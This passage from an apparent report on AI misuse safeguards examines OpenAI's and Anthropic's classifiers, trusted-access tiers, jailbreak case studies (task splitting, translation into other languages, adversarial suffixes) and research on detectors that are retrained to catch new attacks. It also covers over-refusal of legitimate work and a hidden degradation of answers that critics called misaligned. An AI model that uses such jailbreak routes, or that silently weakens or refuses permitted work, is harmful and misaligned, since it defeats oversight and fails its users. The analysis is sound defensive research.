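OpenAI tested the monitors on a collection of deliberately difficult conversations. Some were borderline or probably dangerous cases from real traffic, some were cases that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and others were synthetic examples of behaviour that had not appeared in real traffic. Recall on these conversations may differ a lot from recall in everyday use.

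SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the main model and its safeguards together. On SecureBio's BioTIER collection, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of harmless biology requests, down from 99%. SecureBio counts evasive replies as refusals. Non-refusals can vary widely in risk, so the remaining 17.1% are not all dangerous answers.

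The share of harmless requests refused therefore rose from 1% to 4.7%. If one biology request in 100 were harmful, the newer system would refuse about 17 more harmful requests and 366 more harmless ones in every 10,000. Refusing that many more harmless requests would be hard to justify for most kinds of harm, but it may be reasonable for biological weapons, where those 17 answers could do more damage.

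OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks automatically. One part of this work used about 200,000 GPU hours just to run the model under attack. The search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploiting software flaws, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four private companies then attacked the safeguards and were told which stage had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that unlocked enough forbidden help while leaving the model able to use its skills. OpenAI does not publish how many hours the companies spent, so it is hard to know how much their failure proves.

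A test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why testers need to examine safeguard layers separately as well as together. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio describes asking the model to help evade the checks that DNA manufacturers use to avoid making dangerous sequences. OpenAI's normal safeguards blocked every request, but with the biology classifiers switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1%. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio warns that such help could transfer to harmful sequences.

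SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Testing only the complete system would have given a score of 100% both before and after the fix, so it would not have revealed that one layer had almost completely failed. That failure could have mattered in use, because a jailbreak may get past the classifiers and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users.

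### Enforcement against accounts

When an account reaches a certain level of risk, OpenAI may examine it more closely with automated tools and sometimes human reviewers. The company can then monitor the account more heavily, restrict its access to advanced abilities, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or close the account. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, the company may also notify the police in egregious cases of biological misuse.

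Instead of banning a high-risk account, OpenAI can make the main model more cautious for that account. It trained GPT-6 Astra with a second setting for this purpose. When the setting is on, the model refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity help it would normally give. The user can keep using the model for other work, so a user flagged by mistake is harmed less than they would be by a ban.

Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's product, where one account may send requests from thousands of users. The company can attach a user identifier to each request, so that OpenAI can act against an individual user without cutting off the whole product.

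The system card gives neither the thresholds for enforcement nor the number of accounts affected. Withholding the thresholds makes sense, because an attacker who knew them could stay just below them. The number of suspended accounts would be much less useful to an attacker, and publishing it with the share restored on appeal would help outsiders judge how often the system makes mistakes.

### Wider access for verified users

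Monitors strict enough to stop attackers also block many security defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates from several companies' leading models. OpenAI's answer is Daybreak, a programme that gives approved security workers wider access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives access to general models for authorised defensive work, such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that Daybreak Red also covers more advanced defensive work and offensive tasks.

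OpenAI takes the same approach with some specialised models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* introduced a model in November 2026 for finding and confirming exploitable flaws within limits set by the researcher. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI initially offered the model to a small number of approved customers. In biology, vetted organisations can apply for help with dual-use research through a separate programme. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the safeguards for a life sciences model.

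OpenAI measured how much the Daybreak Blue tier changes what GPT-6 Astra will do. Defenders often build a working demonstration of an exploit to check whether a flaw is serious. The model completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised simulated attacks, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The model is therefore capable of this work, and mainly the safeguards stop ordinary users from getting its help.

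It can be reasonable to answer a verified user and refuse a stranger who sends the same words, because the base rate of intruders can differ between the two groups. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests for a working exploit from the general public come from intruders. Refusing all 1,000 stops the 50 intruders and turns away 950 legitimate users. If only one verified user in 2,000 is an intruder, refusing 2,000 requests, one from each user, would on average stop one intruder and turn away 1,999 legitimate users.

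This depends on verified accounts staying under the control of the people who were vetted. An intruder who steals a Daybreak Blue account gets a model that completes 92% of exploit demonstrations. That makes these accounts worth stealing, so the share of intruders among their users may be higher than the vetting suggests. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security to use the Blue tier, which makes theft harder but doesn't stop a vetted employee from misusing the access.

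Monitoring has to continue for that reason, and OpenAI says it still applies in its trusted access programmes. Even in the Daybreak Blue tier, GPT-6 Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a broader test of advanced cybersecurity tasks, many of which were outside the tier's purpose. Identity checks let the provider relax its rules for some users, but a detector still has to enforce the remaining rules.

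Continued monitoring strengthens the privacy objection. Verified researchers give up anonymity and still have their conversations screened, even though these may contain unpublished results or details of unrepaired flaws. Limiting what the provider stores can leave users with less explanation of its decisions. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra for actions the user didn't ask for, and says this system respects its promises not to retain certain customers' data. As a result, it cannot always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation.

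Exclusion may be the hardest objection to answer. An established security company can prove what it does far more easily than a student, a hobbyist who reports flaws in their spare time or a researcher in a country that OpenAI considers high-risk. Individuals can apply for Daybreak, but the biology programme accepts only organisations. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for users including state and local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and nonprofits. Although the subsidy helps organisations that could pass the checks but not afford access, it does nothing for competent people whom OpenAI cannot verify. They lose more useful work as the rules for standard access become stricter.

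## Claude Fable 5 and the classifier retrained after a reported weakness

Like OpenAI, Anthropic gives vetted users more help with dual-use work than it gives the public. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights but different safeguards. Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organisations that defend critical software. Fable 5 went to everyone else, behind the strictest classifiers Anthropic had ever used. Three days later, Anthropic switched both models off in response to a US government order over a reported weakness. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a retrained classifier that blocked the reported technique but also interrupted ordinary programming more often.

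### Classifiers and fallback at the launch

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. When a classifier fired, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic's API returned a block and a reason, unless the developer had set up the fallback to Opus 4.8.

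Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes the cybersecurity classifier as a cascade of a probe and a language model, like the latest Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges and on attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because it expects widespread abuse to take that form.

Anthropic used a much blunter rule for biology and chemistry, which sent most requests to Opus 4.8. Even the question "What is protein?" caused a downgrade, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

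Early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of requests that the 2026 Constitutional Classifiers would have refused, because one session can contain many requests. Fallbacks were also spread unevenly among users, and a biologist would have seen them constantly while a novelist might never have seen one.

Pre-launch tests suggested that the cybersecurity classifier was hard to evade. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns per task and rewind the conversation when blocked. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short offensive tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. A public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts and produced no universal jailbreak. However, its participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, and they could not rewind conversations or fully automate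 their attacks.

Testers at UK AISI got further, finding a jailbreak within a few hours that produced answers to single questions about offensive work. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a whole one. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, a much more modest aim than stopping every jailbreak.

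### Four categories of use and a safety margin

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published the rules behind the cybersecurity classifiers. They sort requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
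| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, and treat any block as a probable error |

An engineer or an intruder might request the program that reports which servers run flawed software, and it would probably count as low-risk dual use. Penetration testing, in which security staff try to break into a system with its owner's permission, is in a higher-risk category because only the permission separates it from a crime. Anthropic prohibits some techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading antivirus software, because attackers often use them too.

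The rule on finding flaws is the hardest to apply because the right category depends on how obscure the flaws are and on what rival models can find at the time. The classifier can only estimate both when it receives a request to check a program, so some errors near this boundary are unavoidable.

Anthropic handles this kind of uncertainty with a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks on purpose. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cybersecurity requests are harmful. With a threshold of 0.8, a classifier might block 90 of them, along with 100 harmless requests. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might block 98 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. The wider margin would therefore block about 112 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

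The margin can also help block harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. Suppose a disguise lowers every request's score by 0.2. A harmful request that would have scored 0.9 now scores 0.7, which gets past a threshold of 0.8 but not one of 0.5. A probably harmless request drops from 0.6 to 0.4 and gets past both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests in the margin or, sometimes, ambiguous ones. More serious jailbreaks unlock one specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class.

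A wide margin makes reports of jailbreaks harder to interpret. The classifier normally blocks some fairly routine tasks as well as dangerous ones, so a user who gets past it has not necessarily made the model do anything dangerous.

### Hidden degradation of answers about AI development

The launch announcement left out a fourth safeguard. On page 13 of the first system card, Anthropic said it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development" and would not tell the user. These included requests for work on training infrastructure and AI chip design. Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but users could ignore them.

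Researchers protested at once. Critics quoted by Understanding AI objected that academics could no longer measure the model reliably or trust it with research in the public interest. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that a model is misaligned if it becomes less intelligent without notifying its user. Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic relented and announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like requests in the other areas.

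Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's apology and its reasons for having made the safeguard invisible. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, and Anthropic said this had let it launch quickly with very few false positives.

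This argument has some merit, because someone refining a jailbreak needs to know which attempts failed, and a visible block provides that information. But hiding the safeguard also meant that a researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had weakened it, so nobody outside the company could confirm that false positives were rare. Visible fallback lets users report specific errors, and Anthropic needs those reports to correct them. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the category altogether.

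### The Amazon report and the export controls

Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

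The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

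The two sides seem to have judged the report very differently. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Several less capable models it tested, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only a borderline task inside the safety margin.

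These comparisons are good evidence that the examples in the report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence that the technique is harmless. A prompt that gets a model to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones, and Fable 5 is much better than the other models at hard tasks. Ruling this out would require testing the technique on tasks that only a model as capable as Fable 5 can complete. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to such models, but doesn't describe how it tested this.

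The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 had already returned to some American organisations. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and said it would notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks.

### What a 99% block rate shows

Before the return, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Department of Commerce, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

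The 99% figure is the classifier's recall on one technique, measured after Anthropic had trained it to catch that technique. It suggests that the training worked, but it is weak evidence about other techniques. The old safeguards did well in earlier tests, limiting the automated attacker to success on 5% of its tasks and blocking all 30 public jailbreaks that one outside tester tried, yet they missed the technique that Amazon's researchers found.

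If the new classifier responds to the underlying task of finding and exploiting flaws, it should also catch other ways of disguising that task, but a reworded attack may get through if it responds to features of Amazon's prompts. A test of this would leave some variants of the technique out of training and measure recall on them. Anthropic published no such result and did not say how many attempts the 99% is based on.

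As a side effect, the retrained classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so its wider coverage includes a lot of legitimate work. This is weak evidence that it learned something broader than a particular wording, since ordinary programmers don't write like people attempting a jailbreak.

Anthropic did not publish how much false flags increased, but even a small increase affects many people when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of every million coding requests use the reported technique, and the new classifier catches all 10 but wrongly flags an additional 0.5% of harmless requests. It would interrupt about 5,000 harmless requests to stop those 10, so only about 0.2% of the extra flags would be correct.

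The benefit may be even smaller because blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, an attacker may get much the same answer from it. If Anthropic's account of the weakness is correct, the retraining made Fable 5 less useful to programmers and removed very little danger. The government may have had evidence that would change this assessment, but it has not published any.

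### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting one. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic bases the level on four scores:

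- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker then needs expertise to sort good answers from bad.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
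- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took specialists months to find gets zero.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example if a fix will take a long time, but they cannot lower it. If the score for capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

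Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been well above zero, so the assessors would have scored the other three criteria too. If the technique worked only on Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth. The assessors could still have raised the final level, because a new critical flaw in widely used software is one of the listed reasons to do so.

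If the same jailbreak led a model to find Log4Shell today, the capability gain would be zero, because every vulnerability scanner already detects it. The jailbreak would be CJS-0 even if the technique were public and worked at the first attempt. In 2021, the same model behavior would have given an attacker a powerful new capability.

As Anthropic describes them, the examples in the Amazon report would also rate CJS-0, since other models could produce them. The scale could be useful, but the rating depends heavily on who applies it, and a developer has an interest in scoring jailbreaks of its own model low. The level also reflects what testers have demonstrated so far, so a technique rated CJS-0 for finding known flaws would rate higher if someone later used it to find unknown ones.

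Comparing a jailbreak with other available tools is the right way to estimate the extra harm it causes, but the score also falls whenever a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards. If every developer reasons this way, each can cite the others' models to justify weak safeguards, and the ability ends up with no effective safeguard anywhere.

### Fewer fallbacks in later versions

Anthropic first narrowed the biology classifier. It consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Fable 5 now usually answers questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology.

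Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology and drug development. Anthropic says this is because harmful and beneficial research can look alike. For instance, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom.

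A classifier can produce fewer fallbacks because it got better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones or because its developer raised the threshold. Only raising the threshold necessarily lets more harmful requests through. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at subtle distinctions and still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research. Without recall figures from before and after the update, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from better classification.

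Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, changed the cybersecurity rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new version says the model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the compiled version. This rule is much easier for a classifier to apply than the old one, because a request normally shows which kind of code it contains. The rule will still sometimes give the wrong result, since an attacker can download the source code of any open-source project, and some defenders have to examine compiled programs.

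Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'*, gives the same percentage as a fall in false positives. Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean fewer false positives. Fable 5.1 now answers some requests that the classifier was meant to block under the earlier rules, so part of the fall may come from the new policy instead of better detection. Axios also mentions 85% fewer interventions for biology, which is probably the August update counted again, because Fable 5.1 launched with Fable 5's biological safeguards.

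Even after these changes, the classifiers measurably reduced performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so differences in their scores on the same test mainly reflect their safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that fired on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

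Fable 5.1 seems to have kept its predecessor's resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic found the two models comparably robust in an updated version of the test with the automated attacker. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working exploits for known flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and could not complete an exploit with Fable 5.1 alone.

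Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. In one, the model had found and repaired a flaw, which the rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into defensive or educational requests. The rules allow each of these requests, so retraining the classifier to enforce the same rules more accurately wouldn't stop this approach. Anthropic would have to forbid some of that harmless help or judge the requests together. It keeps Fable traffic for 30 days partly to look for attacks spread over many requests.

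Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) also announced wider programmes through which cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply to use Mythos.

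### Do the blocks hurt defenders more than attackers?

Critics of strict classifiers argue that they mostly hinder honest people, because a security engineer who follows the rules loses access to the best tool while a criminal switches to another company's model or an open-weight one. In Anthropic's own tests, several other models could do everything in the Amazon report, which lends support to this argument. The founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models also told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

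Anthropic replies that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone. The broad block let people in other fields use the model in the meantime. Biologists lost little compared with a delay, because Opus 4.8 would have been their best Claude model either way. The argument is weaker for the programmers whom the retrained classifier interrupted in July, because they lost help that they had been getting from Fable 5 in June.

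The critics' argument also depends on criminals having an equally good substitute, and whether they do varies with the task. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 show what Fable 5 could do without its classifiers. In one test, models had to reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description. Mythos 5 succeeded on 83.8% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 on 78.1%, so blocking this work would deny an attacker very little. In another, models had to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, with some of the browser's protections removed. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

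A strict block on writing exploits was easy to justify in June, even though some defenders need exploits too. A block on finding ordinary vulnerabilities was much harder to justify, and Anthropic relaxed that block for source code in September. By then Opus 5, a newer model with looser safeguards than Fable's, was about as good as Mythos 5.1 at finding vulnerabilities, and Anthropic reports that it produced working Firefox exploits in 52.4% of trials. Fable 5.1 still sends flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8, so users flagged by mistake get an answer from a model two steps behind the one they chose.

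## Building detectors from known weaknesses of models

Anthropic used a known weakness to build a better detector when it retrained Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier to block the technique described in Amazon's report. The general procedure has five steps.

1. Someone finds a weakness, through red-teaming, a bug bounty, a user's report or monitoring of real traffic.
2. The developers describe its class, meaning what the attack has in common with others that would work for the same reason.
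3. They generate many varied examples of the class, along with harmless texts that resemble them.
4. They retrain the detector on these examples and set its threshold again.
5. They test it on examples of the class that they kept out of training, on other classes of attack, and on ordinary harmless traffic.

Suppose a model answers dangerous questions when the user presents them as research for a novel. A detector trained only on harmful requests of this kind could learn to flag fiction. It would then catch every held-out example and also block novelists. Adding harmless requests about novels to the training data makes this less likely, and the test on harmless traffic shows whether it worked. Testing on other classes shows whether the detector has learned anything that applies beyond novels.

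### The rapid-response experiment

In 2024, attackers were publicly breaking new defences within hours of their release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that providers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block the whole class after seeing a few examples, rather than rely on a detector that resists every attack in advance. This assumes providers can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, for instance through a review too slow to run during the conversation.

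The researchers used six known jailbreak strategies, such as encoding the request or leading up to it over several turns. For each strategy, they prepared attacks to learn from, similar attacks for testing, and a modified variant. The variants simulated attackers who change a technique after a provider blocks it. Meta's Llama Guard 2 screened the prompts for three main models, including GPT-4o.

A language model then received a successful attack, summarised its strategy and wrote similar attacks for other harmful requests. The researchers made 1,000 such attempts per strategy and compared five ways of using the results:

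- They fine-tuned the guard on the attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- They had a language model write regular expressions, which are patterns that match particular strings of characters.
- They trained a small classifier on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise each prompt's meaning.
- They showed the guard the five known attacks most similar to each new prompt.
- They added a reminder to the prompt that urged the main model to consider the request carefully.

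Fine-tuning worked best. With one observed example per strategy, it reduced the success rate of attacks by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on variants of them. Regular expressions also cut the success rate more than fifteenfold on the strategies they were written for, but their performance dropped much more on the variants, because an attacker can easily change the characters that a pattern matches.

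When the researchers fine-tuned the guard on the observed attacks alone, 12% of all test attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of generated examples. Some generated examples failed to reproduce the original strategy or the harmful request, so developers should check them before training.

The fine-tuned guard refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection. The variants were also modified versions of strategies that the guard had trained on. The 93.6% therefore measures resistance to modified attacks and is weak evidence of resistance to entirely new ones.

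Rapid response also can't undo harm done before the retraining. If a jailbreak produces 200 harmful replies a day and the provider needs five days to find it and update the guard, 1,000 replies get out however good the new guard is. That may be tolerable for spam, but much less so where one reply can do great damage. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone in such cases.

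### Retraining as attacks change

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) later tested whether repeated retraining can keep up with attacks over a longer period. They assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

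Weekly retraining prevented most of this decline. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged one. People labelled only the first month of data, and after that the detector was trained on its own predictions. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for most of those predictions to be right. With only one week of human labels, the self-trained detector did slightly worse than one that was never retrained, with a recall of 97.5% against 98.0% at a false positive rate of 1%.

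Most of the jailbreaks in this collection came from a website where people posted and voted on them. The researchers used the votes to estimate how often people would have used each one on a given day, so the timeline is partly a simulation. They also assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector.

Newer systems automate more of the procedure. The guard in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) identifies prompts unlike its training data and learns from them, reaching its best performance on a new wave of attacks after a median of two updates. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a deployed guard through six rounds of retraining, each triggered by a confirmed failure. The system generates pairs of harmful and harmless examples, then focuses training on those the current guard gets wrong.

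A developer can also look for weaknesses before users find them. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a guard against an automated attacker that keeps developing new attacks, and reports an average recall of 95.0% on nine benchmarks. Recall doesn't measure whether such training also makes a guard block more harmless requests.

### Weaker safeguards in some languages

Some weaknesses can be exploited without any special technique. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in English but answer the same request in Swahili. Translating the training examples into Swahili helps only if a shortage of Swahili examples caused the failure.

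Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the possible causes. They studied refusals by main models, not separate detectors, but anyone who trains a multilingual detector faces the same problem. They tested 61 configurations of commercial models on 315 prompts from a collection of harmful requests, each in ten languages. Ten attempts per prompt in each language produced about 1.9 million replies.

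Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. Here the "student" is a model and the correct answer is a safe reply:

P(safe reply) = σ(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

The function σ turns the total into a probability, as it does in a probe. Here *θ* is the model's general robustness, and *δ* is how much that robustness changes in a particular language. The term *β* is the prompt's difficulty in English, *γ* is the language's general difficulty, and *τ* is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The factor *α* measures how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones. For English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are zero.

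Suppose *α* = 1, *θ* = 2 and *β* = 0, so that the model replies safely in English 88% of the time. If *δ* = −0.2 and *γ* = 0.3 in Swahili, the rate for a typical prompt of the same difficulty falls to 82%. If a prompt also has *τ* = 1.5, its rate falls to 50%. General training data in Swahili might raise the 82% rate, but raising the 50% rate probably requires examples about that prompt's subject.

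Such prompt-specific gaps were most common in Javanese and Swahili, and the largest were concentrated in subjects such as theft and weapons. But in 22 of the 61 configurations, including every Grok and DeepSeek configuration, unsafe replies were most frequent in English, contrary to the general assumption that models are weakest in other languages. The researchers found failures to understand the other languages in only 2.2% of the Grok replies they checked, so such failures don't explain the result. A developer should therefore measure where its own model is weak before deciding which languages need more data.

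Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, but bad translations seem to have caused some of the largest gaps. One translation changed "hot-wire a car" to "warm a car". A detector trained on that sentence as a harmful example could learn to flag harmless requests for help warming up a car. Native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the 945 translations they rated, so developers need to correct or remove such examples before training.

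Accurate translation isn't always enough. Native speakers judged that 12 of 30 perfectly translated prompts with very large gaps contained a concept foreign to the culture or had become less threatening. Thirty prompts are too few to show how common this problem is, but more translations from English would repeat it. Examples written by native speakers about local institutions and crimes would probably help more.

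Some of the prompts were also ambiguous. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 supposedly harmful prompts as benign or mostly harmless, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. This ambiguity did not explain the gaps between languages, but a detector trained to flag such prompts would produce false positives in every language. Relabeling the prompts would fix this. Zhang and colleagues left retraining on the gaps to future work, so these implications for training data are untested.

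### Filters for improbable text

A detector can also use a statistical side effect of an attack. In 2023, researchers published a program that searches for strings of tokens that make a model comply when added to a forbidden request. The strings looked like gibberish, which suggested a simple filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of *t* tokens,

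perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token *i* after processing the earlier ones. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8, about the same as if the model had been choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. Four tokens of gibberish with a probability of 0.001 each have a perplexity of 1,000.

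Ordinary text can dilute this signal. A prompt with 80 tokens at a probability of 0.1 and then 20 at 0.001 has an overall perplexity of only 25. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) therefore also tested a filter that examines ten tokens at a time in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. In this example, a window within the last 20 tokens would have a perplexity of 1,000. Both versions of the filter caught at least 99% of the prompts with machine-generated strings, but on average they also flagged 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions, respectively, which is far too many for a filter that blocks requests by itself.

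In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) found that short phrases, computer code and text in languages other than English can have high perplexity. Some harmless prompts had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. Many of these prompts were very short, whereas an attack string makes a prompt longer, so they trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks but none of 23 jailbreaks written by people.

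People write jailbreaks in ordinary sentences, whose tokens are about as probable as those of any other text. When Jain and colleagues made an automated search program favour probable tokens, its attacks soon lost most of their effect, but later programs produce readable attacks that work. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reported that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against unreadable attacks hidden in emails but poorly against readable ones.

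Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, compared 1,012 attacks, most of them from methods that aim for fluency, with 1,012 harmless prompts of similar perplexity. The AUC of whole-prompt perplexity was between 0.46 and 0.51 for six models, which is no better than chance. These results show that fluent attacks fall within the normal perplexity range of harmless text, but they do not describe ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose the harmless prompts to make perplexity uninformative.

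Their own detector looks for a lasting change within the prompt. At each token it measures the model's uncertainty about the next one and computes *Z*, the difference from the typical uncertainty in the system prompt, in units of its normal variation. It then keeps a running total:

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *Z*ₜ)

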